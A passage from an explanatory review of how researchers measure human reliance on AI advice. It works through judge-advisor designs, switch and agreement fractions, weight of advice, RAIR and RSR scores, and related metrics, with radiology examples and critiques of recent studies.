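Under the alertness rule, the radiologist overrides the software whenever it passes a scan on which she sees a tumour. This happens 41 times, and she is wrong in 28 of them. By the common standard, those 28 overrides are under-reliance. If the strategy were graded only on who is more likely to be right, all 41 would count as mistakes. But the 28 wrong overrides lose 140 units in total, and the 13 right ones save 1,300. The strategy standard therefore has to include expected losses as well as chances. Guo and colleagues do this by measuring people's decisions against the payoff a perfectly rational decision-maker could expect.

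The best rule also depends on how common tumours are. If only 10 of the 200 scans contained one, the alertness rule would lead to a loss of 526 units, compared with 390 for following the software, because its extra follow-ups would outweigh the few additional tumours it found.

### Accepting, overriding or checking

Outside experiments, people can often check the advice before deciding. *PA-User* (2026) simulates users who accept, verify or discard each item of content, depending on their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left. When nothing is at stake, they accept everything.

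Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs 100, the AI is wrong in one case out of five, and a check always finds the error. Accepting without checking costs 20 on average, so a check is worthwhile if it costs less than 20. Disagreement between the person and the AI helps show which cases to check. In the radiologist's 100 scans, the software was wrong on 32% of the scans where it disagreed with the radiologist and 12% of those where they agreed. If an error again costs 100, a check costing 20 would be worthwhile only on the scans where they disagreed.

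When a check finds an error, someone has to redo the task. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this cost in a model of workers who can do a task themselves or delegate it to an AI, with or without checking. If redoing the task costs 30, catching an error saves 70 instead of 100, and the most a perfect check is worth falls from 20 to 14. A check that finds only three in four errors is worth at most 10.50.

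In this model, a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can make the worker switch abruptly between doing the task herself, delegating it with checks and delegating it without them. Suppose a perfect check costs $10, an error costs $100 and corrections are free. She should check every answer if the AI is wrong 11% of the time and none if it is wrong 9% of the time. A drop in the AI's error rate from 11% to 9% would reduce her average cost per answer from $10 to $9, but it would also raise errors in the finished work from none to 9 in 100. Accepting all of an AI's answers can therefore be a sound choice for someone who has compared the costs, even though it lets every error through.

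However, the person who decides whether to check the advice may not bear the full cost of an error. If software is wrong in one case in five, and an error costs a hospital and its patients 100 but the radiologist only 30, she has reason to check only when checking costs her less than 6. The hospital would want her to check at any cost below 20.

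## How do researchers tell that a person relied on the advice?

Suppose the radiologist signs a report that agrees with her software. She may have changed her mind when she saw its answer, or she may have found the tumour herself. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what she would have decided without the advice. Most ask for her answer before they show her the software's.

### The judge and the adviser

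This procedure comes from psychology experiments in which people took advice from other people. In 1995 Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced the judge-advisor system, in which one participant, the judge, makes the decision and another, the advisor, can only recommend. In a typical task the judge estimates the distance between two cities, sees the advisor's estimate, and may then revise her own.

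Psychologists became interested in how much judges revise their estimates because combining estimates usually improves them. If a judge estimates a 520 km distance at 400 km and an adviser estimates it at 600 km, their errors are 120 km and 80 km, but the average of their estimates is off by only 20 km. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported in 2000 that judges nevertheless gave more weight to their own estimates than to the adviser's. According to *Trust is a two way street*, Sniezek and Lyn Van Swol found in 2001 that judges who trusted their advisers were more likely to take the advice, and more confident after using it. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed this research in *Advice taking and decision-making*.

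AI researchers kept the arrangement but replaced the adviser with a model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, date the surge in such studies to around 2020 and note that most used models that predict a single label. For example, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions with four possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw each question again with their own choice and the AI's advice, and could change their answer.

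Some experiments record more than the two answers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, before and after the advice. In between, they had to pick out the features that the AI's explanation highlighted, to show that they had read it. This check makes the data cleaner, but radiologists, for example, don't have to prove at work that they have read their software's explanations.

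### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer, counting only those where their initial answer differed from the advice. The next example follows three radiologists who each read 100 scans.

| | First answers that match the software | Changes to the software's answer | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction |
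|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0% |
| Radiologist B | 60 | 20 of 40 | 80% | 50% |
| Radiologist C | 80 | 10 of 20 | 90% | 50% |

Two radiologists can agree with the software equally often even if one ignores it and the other switches to its answer in half of their disagreements. If nobody abandons a first answer that matches the software's, the agreement fraction is *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*, where *m* is the share of first answers that match and *s*, the switch fraction, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the software's answer. A high agreement fraction can therefore come from similar skills, deference to the software, or both.

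He and colleagues restrict their finer measures to cases of initial disagreement, because the other cases do not clearly signal reliance. That is reasonable, but it excludes cases where a person acts on advice that matches their initial judgment. Suppose the radiologist is only 60% sure that a scan is clear, the software also calls it clear, and she decides not to ask a colleague for a second opinion. She has acted on the software's advice without changing her answer. Confidence ratings before and after the advice would at least show that it had reassured her.

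The switch fraction is also calculated from fewer cases than the agreement fraction. Someone who makes 15 decisions and initially agrees with the AI on 9 of them has only 6 chances to switch, so each switch changes her score by about 17 percentage points.

Not every switch to the AI's answer results from the advice. If a question has two possible answers, a person who first disagreed with the AI and changes her mind after thinking again will end up agreeing with it. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by asking for a second answer on some trials without showing any advice. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) used blocks of 50 trials in which 10 had no adviser, and trials like these could provide the comparison. If a question has more than two possible answers, the advice may also lead a person to choose a third answer, which does not count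 as a switch to the AI.

Neither fraction shows whether radiologist B's 20 changes corrected mistakes or introduced them.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, a person can take part of the advice. Researchers measure how much she took with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a hospital manager expects 40 emergency patients tomorrow, an AI predicts 60, and she settles on 55. The AI's prediction was 20 higher than her first estimate, and she raised her estimate by 15, so the weight she gave the advice is 15/20 = 0.75.

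| Final estimate | Weight of advice | What she did |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | −0.25 | Moved away from the advice |
| 40 | 0 | Kept her own estimate |
| 50 | 0.5 | Split the difference |
| 55 | 0.75 | Moved most of the way |
| 60 | 1 | Adopted the advice |
| 65 | 1.25 | Went past the advice |

If the AI had also predicted 40, the denominator would be zero and the weight would be undefined. The manager might have planned her staffing much more confidently because the AI agreed with her, but neither the weight nor the switch fraction would measure that effect.

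Weights outside the range from 0 to 1 are hard to interpret. A manager who ends at 65 may have taken the AI's forecast as a sign that something unusual was coming, or she may have remembered a football match in town. One who ends at 35 may distrust the AI so much that she treats its forecast as evidence for the opposite, or she may have mistyped. Researchers often set negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. This keeps odd cases from distorting the average, but it treats the manager who ended at 35 as if she had kept her own estimate.

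A small gap between the initial forecast and the advice can also distort the weight. If the AI predicts 41 and the manager moves from 40 to 43, her weight is 3, though she changed her forecast by only three patients. Some researchers drop such trials. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) also fits one weight to all rounds by least squares, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the initial forecast. Suppose the manager moves her forecast 15 patients toward the advice on Monday, when the gap is 20, and does not move it on Tuesday, when the gap is 2. Her weights are 0.75 and 0, which average 0.375. The least-squares weight is (20 × 15 + 2 × 0) / (20² + 2²), or about 0.74, because Tuesday's small gap gives that round little influence.

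The same method works with two advisers. When participants saw forecasts from both an "enterprise AI" and a "personal AI", the fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own initial forecast. With these weights, a manager who started at 40 and received forecasts of 60 from the enterprise AI and 50 from the personal AI would be expected to give a final estimate of about 50.

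An average weight may not reflect how any one person used the advice. If half the managers adopt every forecast and the other half ignore every one, the average is 0.5, the same as if every manager had moved halfway to each forecast. When the answers are yes or no, each weight is either 0 or 1, and the average is the switch fraction.

### Asking before or after the advice

All the measures except the agreement fraction need an initial answer, which only a two-step design provides. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Twenty used a two-step design and four used a one-step design, with some using both. Eight reported the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction. Two-step designs are probably less common in the field as a whole, because the review left out studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy.

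A one-step design is closer to ordinary use, because most people who ask a chatbot about a tenancy dispute don't write down their own view first. But the researcher sees only the final decision. She can estimate the advice's average effect by giving the same cases to a second group without AI. If that group matches the AI's answers 59% of the time, and people who see the advice match them 73% of the time, the advice raised agreement by 14 percentage points, though she still can't tell which decisions it changed.

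The two-step design shows how each decision changes, but answering first may also alter the final decision. A person who has committed to an answer may defend it, and she has also spent longer on the case than she otherwise would. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that answering first reduced over-reliance, and Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. The first answer may also be unreliable, because someone who knows that advice is coming and that only her final answer counts has little reason to work hard on the first one. If she then switched to the AI's answer, it would look like deference even though she had never made up her mind.

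Spillner, Ringe and colleagues compared the two designs directly in *Not All Trust is the Same* (March 2026). They recruited 300 people online and analysed the responses of 298. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and used grades, family background and tuition payments to judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI's prediction was shown to 152 participants at once, while the other 146 answered before seeing it. About half of each group also saw an explanation listing the three facts that best fitted the prediction.

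Spillner and colleagues simulated the AI, fixing its answers in advance and making 4 of the 15 wrong. They did this to keep the AI close to human performance, because real models could easily predict these outcomes with more than 95% accuracy. Participants received £3 regardless of how well they did, and learned how many answers they had got right only at the end.

People who answered first were more likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong (*p* = .001). Their odds of agreeing were about 1.6 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 61%. They also agreed slightly more often across all cases, but not by a statistically significant amount (*p* = .06). If commitment to a first answer had been the main influence, they should have agreed with the AI less often.

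Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. Alternatively, the AI may have confirmed mistakes they had already made, leaving them no reason to look again. The published switch fraction combines right and wrong advice, so it can't show which explanation is right. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, and other students might have produced a different result. The experiment is good evidence that asking people to answer first does not always protect them from wrong advice, but weak evidence that it usually makes things worse.

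The design had no overall effect on trust, which participants reported on a five-point scale. Among those who saw explanations, average trust was 3.34 when they answered before seeing the advice and 3.09 when they did not. Without explanations, the averages were 3.20 and 3.25. A researcher who tested explanations only in a two-step design might therefore conclude that they raise trust, but that would be wrong for a product that shows its advice immediately.

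Roughly four-fifths of the agreement in these results would also have existed if nobody had looked at the AI's predictions. Participants' final decisions matched the AI's 73% of the time, but those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction switched in only 35% of disagreements. By the formula above, about 59% of first answers must already have matched, though this is approximate because the 73% covers both designs. Trust had a correlation of only .25 with each of the two behavioural measures.

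Spillner and colleagues recommend using the two-step design to study how people's judgement complements an AI's, and testing a product in the workflow its users will have. That seems right, so a switch fraction measured in the laboratory should not be treated as a measure of behaviour in a one-step product.

### Handing over the decision unseen

All these experiments study adoption, in which people see the advice before they decide what to do with it. In delegation, a person lets the AI act before she has seen its answer. For example, a radiologist delegates if she lets the software clear a batch of scans she never opens. She can base that decision on the software's track record and the type of scan, but she can't notice that a particular answer looks odd. She also has no initial answer, so researchers can't calculate a switch fraction or a weight of advice and can only record which cases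 she handed over.

Some choices fall between relying on advice and not relying on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) showed people three AI advisers' replies to each of eight dilemmas and asked which adviser they would want to consult about a similar decision. Separately, it asked whether they would write a message themselves or let one of the advisers draft it. People chose before seeing a draft and knew they could edit it before it was sent, so letting an adviser write it did not yet mean accepting what it wrote.

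In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded both delegation and adoption by the same people. They ran 24 matches of a trivia game with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each game or round, teams picked two AI teammates from 16 agents. The agents were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

The delegation questions were read aloud, with clues that became easier, and any player could interrupt to answer. A wrong interruption lost points and barred the whole team from answering that question again. Teams couldn't check an AI's answer before the AI gave it, but they could mute the AI for the rest of the game. After a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

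Gor and colleagues count 387 delegation decisions, which correspond to the recorded responses to these questions. Teams muted an AI only about 150 times. Leaving an AI on therefore counts as delegating to it, even if the players gave it no thought.

The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have with the AIs always active. Compared with the best possible timing, 73% of mutings came too late and 18% too early, the early ones by an average of 9.8 questions. The paper also reports that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, which is inconsistent with those figures, because the early mutings could make the overall average at most 1.8 questions early. The estimates also have a gap that is hard to avoid, because when an AI interrupted with a wrong answer, nobody could know whether a human teammate would have answered correctly.

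In each of the 1,440 adoption decisions, the team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw both AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Only the final answer counted for points. Muted AIs still made suggestions here, so a team could use an AI's knowledge without letting that AI speak for the team. Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random.

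Gor and colleagues report two kinds of error. A team missed good advice if it kept a wrong first answer even though an AI's output contained the right one, and it was misled if it abandoned a right answer for an AI's wrong one.

| | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed good advice** | 998 | 3.9% |
| Team unsure of its first answer | 820 | 1.1% |
| Team confident in its first answer | 178 | 16.9% |
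| One AI shared the team's wrong answer | 31 | 64.5% |
| **Misled by wrong advice** | 666 | 1.7% |
| Neither AI shared the team's right answer | 62 | 12.9% |

The overall rate of missed advice is low in large part because the team often had no strong view of its own. Teams that were confident and wrong ignored the right answer about one time in six. About half of all the missed opportunities came from just 31 cases, in which one AI repeated the team's mistake while the other had the right answer.

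These figures need some caution because the two sets of cases add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions recorded. The sets should not overlap, since a first answer can't be both right and wrong. The abstract that Gor and colleagues published in the July 2026 conference proceedings gives slightly different rates: 3.7% missed, 1.5% misled, and 60.7% missed when an AI shared the team's mistake.

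Both versions present missed advice as the more common error, but teams had few real chances to be misled. In 604 of the 666 cases counted as such chances, at least one AI backed the team's right answer. When neither did, teams gave up the right answer about one time in eight. The overall rate of 1.7% is therefore low as much because the AIs rarely contradicted a correct team as because the players resisted bad advice.

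## How is reliance scored as appropriate or inappropriate?

Suppose the radiologist calls a scan clear, the software marks a tumour, and she changes her report to match. Under the common standard, the biopsy result determines whether her reliance was appropriate. A researcher who has her initial answer, the software's advice and her final answer can mark each right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Researchers disagree about what to call these outcomes and which to count.

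### Eight outcomes and three sets of labels

Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed, and each view has its own labels.

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | (no label) | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | (no label) | Beneficial under-reliance |
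| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | (no label) | Detrimental under-reliance |
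| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | (no label) | Beneficial reliance |

Traditionally, reliance is scored using only the advice and the person's final answer. A wrong final answer counts as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and as under-reliance if the advice was right.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view in 2023. They label only the four outcomes in which either the initial answer or the advice was right, but not both. If the radiologist and the software both say "clear" and she signs "clear", nobody can tell whether she relied on the software or on herself. If she and the software agree but she then gives a different answer, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word and think of it as collaboration.

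The dominance view comes from Cabitza and colleagues, who study how far a technology comes to dominate the person using it. They label all eight outcomes, calling each "beneficial" if the final answer was right and "detrimental" if it was wrong. They use "over-reliance" to mean giving up one's own answer for the AI's, so it can be beneficial when the AI is right. Other researchers use the word only for accepting wrong advice, so anyone comparing papers has to check which sense is meant.

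Ten of the 22 studies take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, and in nearly half the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. The scores in this literature therefore come mainly from lay people and crowdworkers, and rarely from people like the radiologist.

None of the labels describes why a person followed or rejected the advice. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that scores based only on outcomes cannot separate active, reasoned reliance from passive compliance. The same is true of overrides. One radiologist may reject a wrong reading because she noticed a metal implant, and another because she rejects everything the software reports. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), list algorithm aversion as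 a bias that can lead to a correct override.

### Scoring 200 decisions

The following invented example shows how the scores differ. Two groups each make the same 200 decisions, and each decision has two possible answers. Before anyone sees the advice, the right and wrong answers divide up like this in both groups:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 110 | 20 |
| Person wrong | 50 | 20 |

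People working alone are right 65% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. Nobody changes an answer that matches the AI's, so the groups can differ only in the 70 decisions where the person and the AI initially disagree. Group A switches to the AI's answer in 30 of the 50 disagreements where the AI is right and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. Group B switches in 37 of the 50 and in 5 of the 20. Both groups switch 42 times, so they have the same switch fraction (42 of 70, or 0.60) and the same agreement fraction (172 of 200, or 86%).

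Schemmer and colleagues calculate two scores from the disagreements. The first is relative AI reliance, or RAIR:

RAIR = switches to right advice / cases where the initial answer was wrong and the advice right

The second is relative self-reliance, or RSR:

RSR = right initial answers kept / cases where the initial answer was right and the advice wrong

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person who scores 1 on both has followed all the correct advice she needed and rejected all the incorrect advice that contradicted her. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve this in practice, because some of the AI's errors are random.

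| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (traditional over-reliance) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Right advice rejected (traditional under-reliance) | 20 of 160 (12.5%) | 13 of 160 (8%) |
| RAIR | 30/50 = 0.60 | 37/50 = 0.74 |
| RSR | 8/20 = 0.40 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Final accuracy | 74% | 81% |

Group B did better on all these measures, but how badly group A did depends on the measure. By the traditional count, group A accepted 80% of the wrong recommendations, or 32 in total. In 20 of those cases, the person already held the wrong answer before seeing the advice. Group A switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice only 12 times. A person who never looked at the AI's advice would still be counted as accepting half of the wrong recommendations.

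According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the main problem with the traditional view is that it does not separate reliance from results that would have occurred anyway. Schemmer and colleagues add that the distinction matters ethically, because the AI may have persuaded someone to make a mistake she would not have made alone.

The traditional rate depends on both a person's skill at the task and her response to the advice. Group A started with the wrong answer in half of the 40 cases and switched to it in 60% of the other half, so its rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. If a training course helps people start with the right answer in 30 of those cases instead of 20, but leaves them just as willing to switch, the rate falls to 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%. A researcher who doesn't have the initial answers might conclude that the course taught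 people to resist bad advice, although it only improved their skill at the task.

The traditional count is still useful. A hospital that wants to know how many of the software's mistakes end up in signed reports should count all 32, because the patient is no better off if the radiologist made the same mistake first. The count also works in a one-step design, where there is no initial answer to record. For such designs, Schemmer and colleagues suggest approximating their own scores by building a model from people's unaided answers to predict what a person would have said. They accept that both this method and the two-step design are only approximations.

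### When is a pair of scores good enough?

RAIR and RSR are matters of degree, so researchers also need to decide what level counts as appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues propose that this level should depend on the task and its goal. When the goal is performance, they call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, a result known as complementary performance.

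To do better than the AI alone, a person has to gain more by keeping right answers than she loses by rejecting right advice. If nothing changes in the cases where the person and the AI agree, the condition is

RSR × (cases where only the person was right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI was right)

Group A fails the condition because it kept 8 right answers (0.40 × 20) and lost 20 by rejecting right advice (0.40 × 50). Group B passes because it kept 15 and lost 13. The condition compares the pair only with the AI. That is enough here because the AI is more accurate than the people. If the people were more accurate, they would also have to gain more from right advice than they lost to wrong advice.

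Group B passes by only two decisions in 200, and the result depends on the AI as well as on the group. Suppose a better model alone is right in 60 cases instead of 50, and the people alone are right in 10 instead of 20. If group B's RAIR and RSR stayed the same, it would keep an average of 7.5 of its own right answers and miss 15.6 of the AI's. Its reliance would no longer be appropriate by this definition even though its members responded to right and wrong advice exactly as before, so failing the test doesn't show that people became worse at judging advice.

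### An experiment with hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tried out their scores in an online experiment with 200 participants, one of whom they excluded. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The fakes came from a published collection of deceptive reviews written by crowdworkers, so the right answers were known. Participants classified each review and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise both. They earned 12 cents for each right answer on top of a fixed payment.

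Half of the participants saw only the prediction. The other half also saw the words that had influenced it most, highlighted in colours that showed the direction and strength of their influence. The model was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on eight and wrong on eight. They did not tell participants how accurate it was.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with highlighted words |
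|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of initial answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlighting raised RAIR by about 9 percentage points (*p* = .05) but had no significant effect on RSR (*p* = .54). It seems to have helped people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice. Neither group achieved complementary performance, because their final accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy when working alone.

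Participants in the first group switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of cases when it was right (their RAIR) and 28% when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Schemmer and colleagues take the group's RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but the comparison with RAIR suggests it was high mainly because they seldom switched. The highlighting widened the gap between the switching rates, to 39% and 31%.

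It is less clear whether the highlighting made people more discerning or just more willing to switch. RSR fell only slightly, but the estimate is imprecise, and a fall of 9 points would also fit the data. The change in accuracy is better evidence. Between their initial and final answers, participants who saw the highlighting became 2.5 points more accurate and the others became 1.6 points less accurate, a significant difference (*p* = .02). More switching alone should not have raised accuracy, because people were slightly more accurate than the AI on these reviews. But the difference is only about two-thirds of a review in 16, on a task where people do little better than chance.

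The experiment also shows why researchers need both scores. Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as would be expected if trust makes people switch more often whether or not the advice is right. Trust would look helpful if researchers reported only RAIR and harmful if they reported only RSR.

### Combining the two scores

Ibrahim and colleagues note that appropriate reliance requires both accepting helpful advice and rejecting unhelpful advice, but that studies often measure the two separately. Other studies test whether people with AI are more accurate than people without it, instead of scoring reliance.

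Measuring only over-reliance or only under-reliance can make a harmful change look like progress. Suppose a warning message makes group A switch half as often, in 15 of the 50 cases where the AI is right and 6 of the 20 where it is wrong. RSR rises from 0.40 to 0.70, a large drop in over-reliance, but RAIR falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and final accuracy from 74% to 69.5%. *How Do We Measure Over-Reliance?* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and Malizia, 2026), a short work-in-progress paper, includes measures of such unwanted effects. It also rewrites existing measures of over-reliance as probabilities and calculates them all on one synthetic data set, so that researchers can see what each one captures.

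The two main views differ in which decisions they count when scoring over-reliance. When there are two possible answers, traditional over-reliance is the probability that the final answer is wrong, given that the advice was wrong. Under the appropriateness view, the initial answer must also have been right, and the probability becomes 1 − RSR. For group A, the first probability is 80% and the second is 60%.

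*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tests ways to improve people's reliance on language models, combines the two scores in an appropriate reliance ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = RAIR / (1 − RSR)

The ratio divides the rate at which people switch when the advice is right by the rate at which they switch when it is wrong. A ratio of 1 means that they are equally likely to switch either way. Group A's ratio is 0.60/0.60 = 1.0, so it would have done equally well by switching on a random 60% of its disagreements. Group B's is 0.74/0.25 = 2.96, so it was about three times as likely to take right advice as wrong advice. The warning message in the last example would leave group A's ratio at 1.0, as it should, because people had not become any better at telling good advice from bad.

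However, the ratio doesn't measure whether people switched often enough. Suppose a cautious group C switches in 10 of the 50 cases where the AI is right and 1 of the 20 where it is wrong. Its ratio is 0.20/0.05 = 4.0, the best of the three groups, but its final accuracy is 69.5%, the worst. A group that was never misled would have no ratio, because the denominator would be zero.

Five of the studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis report a simpler combined measure, accuracy with initial disagreement, which is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person ends up right. It is 54% for group A, 74% for group B and 41% for group C, the same order as their final accuracy. Someone who always followed the AI would be right in 71% of these disagreements, so only group B did better than that. A low score can come from ignoring right advice or accepting wrong advice, and researchers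 still need RAIR and RSR to tell which.

These measures need some adjustment when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose the radiologist suspects pneumonia, the software reports a fracture, and the patient has a tumour. She will be wrong whether or not she switches, so the case counts towards neither RAIR nor RSR. For its questions from the LSAT (the American law school admission test), *To Rely or Not to Rely?* treats all wrong answers as equally wrong and counts reliance on wrong advice as over-reliance. By that rule, a person who switches from one wrong answer to another has over-relied, although the advice did her no harm. For numerical estimates, the paper counts any movement towards the advice as reliance, so moving 1% of the way counts the same as adopting the advice completely.

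### How few decisions count

RAIR and RSR each use only a small part of the data. In the 200-decision example, the person is right and the AI is wrong in one case in ten, so a participant who makes 20 decisions will have about two that count towards her RSR and five that count towards her RAIR. With two cases, her RSR can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If she has a steady 75% chance of resisting wrong advice, she will score 1 a little over half the time, 0.5 more than a third of the time and 0 about one time in sixteen. About one participant in eight will have no cases that count towards RSR, and therefore no RSR score.

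To estimate one person's RSR to within about 10 percentage points, a researcher would need roughly 70 cases that count, which would take about 700 decisions. Group averages are much more precise, because 100 participants with two cases each provide 200. So an experiment of ordinary size may be able to compare two interfaces, but it can't identify which participants are prone to over-reliance.

The researcher also has to decide how to combine participants. Suppose one participant keeps her answer in all four of her cases and another switches to the AI's answer in his only case. RSR is 4/5 = 0.80 if the researcher pools the cases, but 0.50 if she averages the two participants' scores. Both methods are valid, but scores from papers that use different methods are not directly comparable.

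One remedy is to show more wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues gave each participant eight wrong recommendations, and because initial answers were right about 55% of the time, roughly four cases per participant counted towards RSR. But people who see an AI give wrong advice half the time may become warier than they would with a model that is right 86% of the time.

Experts are even harder to score. If a specialist is right on 95% of scans alone, the software is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, then the software is right and the specialist wrong on 4 scans in 100. A 20-scan session would usually include at most one case that counts toward her RAIR. Her cases would also all be scans that a specialist got wrong, while a novice's would include many easy ones. If the specialist scored lower, it might be because her cases were harder. Random assignment prevents this problem when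 a study compares two interfaces, but not when it compares experts with novices.

Campagner and colleagues criticize RAIR and RSR for using so few cases and propose odds ratios that include every decision. Their measure of automation bias divides the odds of being misled by the odds of correctly resisting wrong advice, where both odds are out of all the decisions made. Group A was misled in 12 of 200 decisions and resisted in 8, so its score is (12/188) / (8/192) = 1.53. Group B's is (5/195) / (15/185) = 0.32. A score above 1 means that people were misled more often than they resisted. (They state that the score is 1 when RSR is 0, but by their own formula it is 1 when RSR is 0.5.)

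Campagner and colleagues argue that this gives a larger effective sample, and hence less uncertainty, but that seems doubtful. Dividing 12 by 8 gives 1.50, almost the same as the 1.53 from the full calculation. If group A made another 200 decisions and agreed with the AI on all of them, the score would fall only to 1.52. Those extra decisions don't show how people respond when wrong advice contradicts them. With either formula, the uncertainty about that response comes from the same 20 cases.

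### When the AI agrees

The appropriateness view leaves out cases where the person and the AI start with the same answer, 130 of the 200 in the example. Most of these may be harmless, but in 20 of them the AI confirms the person's mistake. If that reassurance stops a radiologist from asking for a second opinion, RAIR, RSR and the switch fraction don't measure the effect.

RAIR and RSR also don't measure improvement on shared mistakes. Suppose an explanation shows that the software looked at the wrong part of the scan, and this leads group B to look again and correct 5 of the 20 shared mistakes. Its final accuracy would rise from 81% to 83.5%, but its RAIR and RSR would stay the same.

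Campagner and colleagues try to score these cases by asking people how confident they are before and after the advice. They count reliance as appropriate when the person switches to right advice, correctly overrides wrong advice, or corrects a mistake shared with the AI. They also count agreement as appropriate if the person becomes more confident when both are right, or less confident when both are wrong. The score is the share of all recommendations that meet one of these conditions. If group B became more confident in 60 of its 110 shared right answers and less confident in 4 of its 20 shared mistakes, it would score (37 + 15 + 60 + 4)/200 = 58%.

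They applied this and other measures to four medical studies in which doctors gave an initial answer before seeing the AI's advice. The doctors looked for lesions in knee MRI scans, classified heartbeat patterns in ECGs, looked for spinal fractures in X-rays, or assessed bleeding and inflammation in endoscopy videos. The paper reports totals of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, but its descriptions of the four studies add up to 314 clinicians and about 13,900 decisions. Most of the clinicians and decisions came from the endoscopy study.

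| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Odds of a right decision with AI, relative to without | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |

The influence index is the rise in agreement with the AI from initial to final answers, corrected for chance agreement. Like the switch fraction, it counts right and wrong advice alike. If the two possible answers came up equally often, groups A and B would both score about 0.42.

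Appropriate influence compares a group's appropriate reliance with what chance would produce, and a negative value means that the group did worse than chance. The X-ray study scored −0.22 even though its doctors benefited most from the AI, and the scoring method may be the reason. Campagner and colleagues assume that, by chance, confidence is equally likely to rise or fall, but it can also stay the same. If a doctor is right, gives the highest confidence rating from the start and sees the AI agree, she cannot raise her rating, so the case counts against her. The paper also gives the ECG study a score for appropriate reliance, but its description of that study mentions no confidence ratings.

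The counts of changed decisions are easier to interpret. In the MRI study, radiologists changed their diagnosis on about 6% of scans, but only about half of these changes brought them into agreement with the AI. If each scan had two possible answers, as the measures assume, the radiologists in the other half switched away from an answer that matched the AI's. These switches did more harm than good, according to the paper's rounded figures. RAIR and RSR would have excluded all of them because the radiologist and the AI initially agreed, so the harm is some evidence that cases of initial agreement matter.

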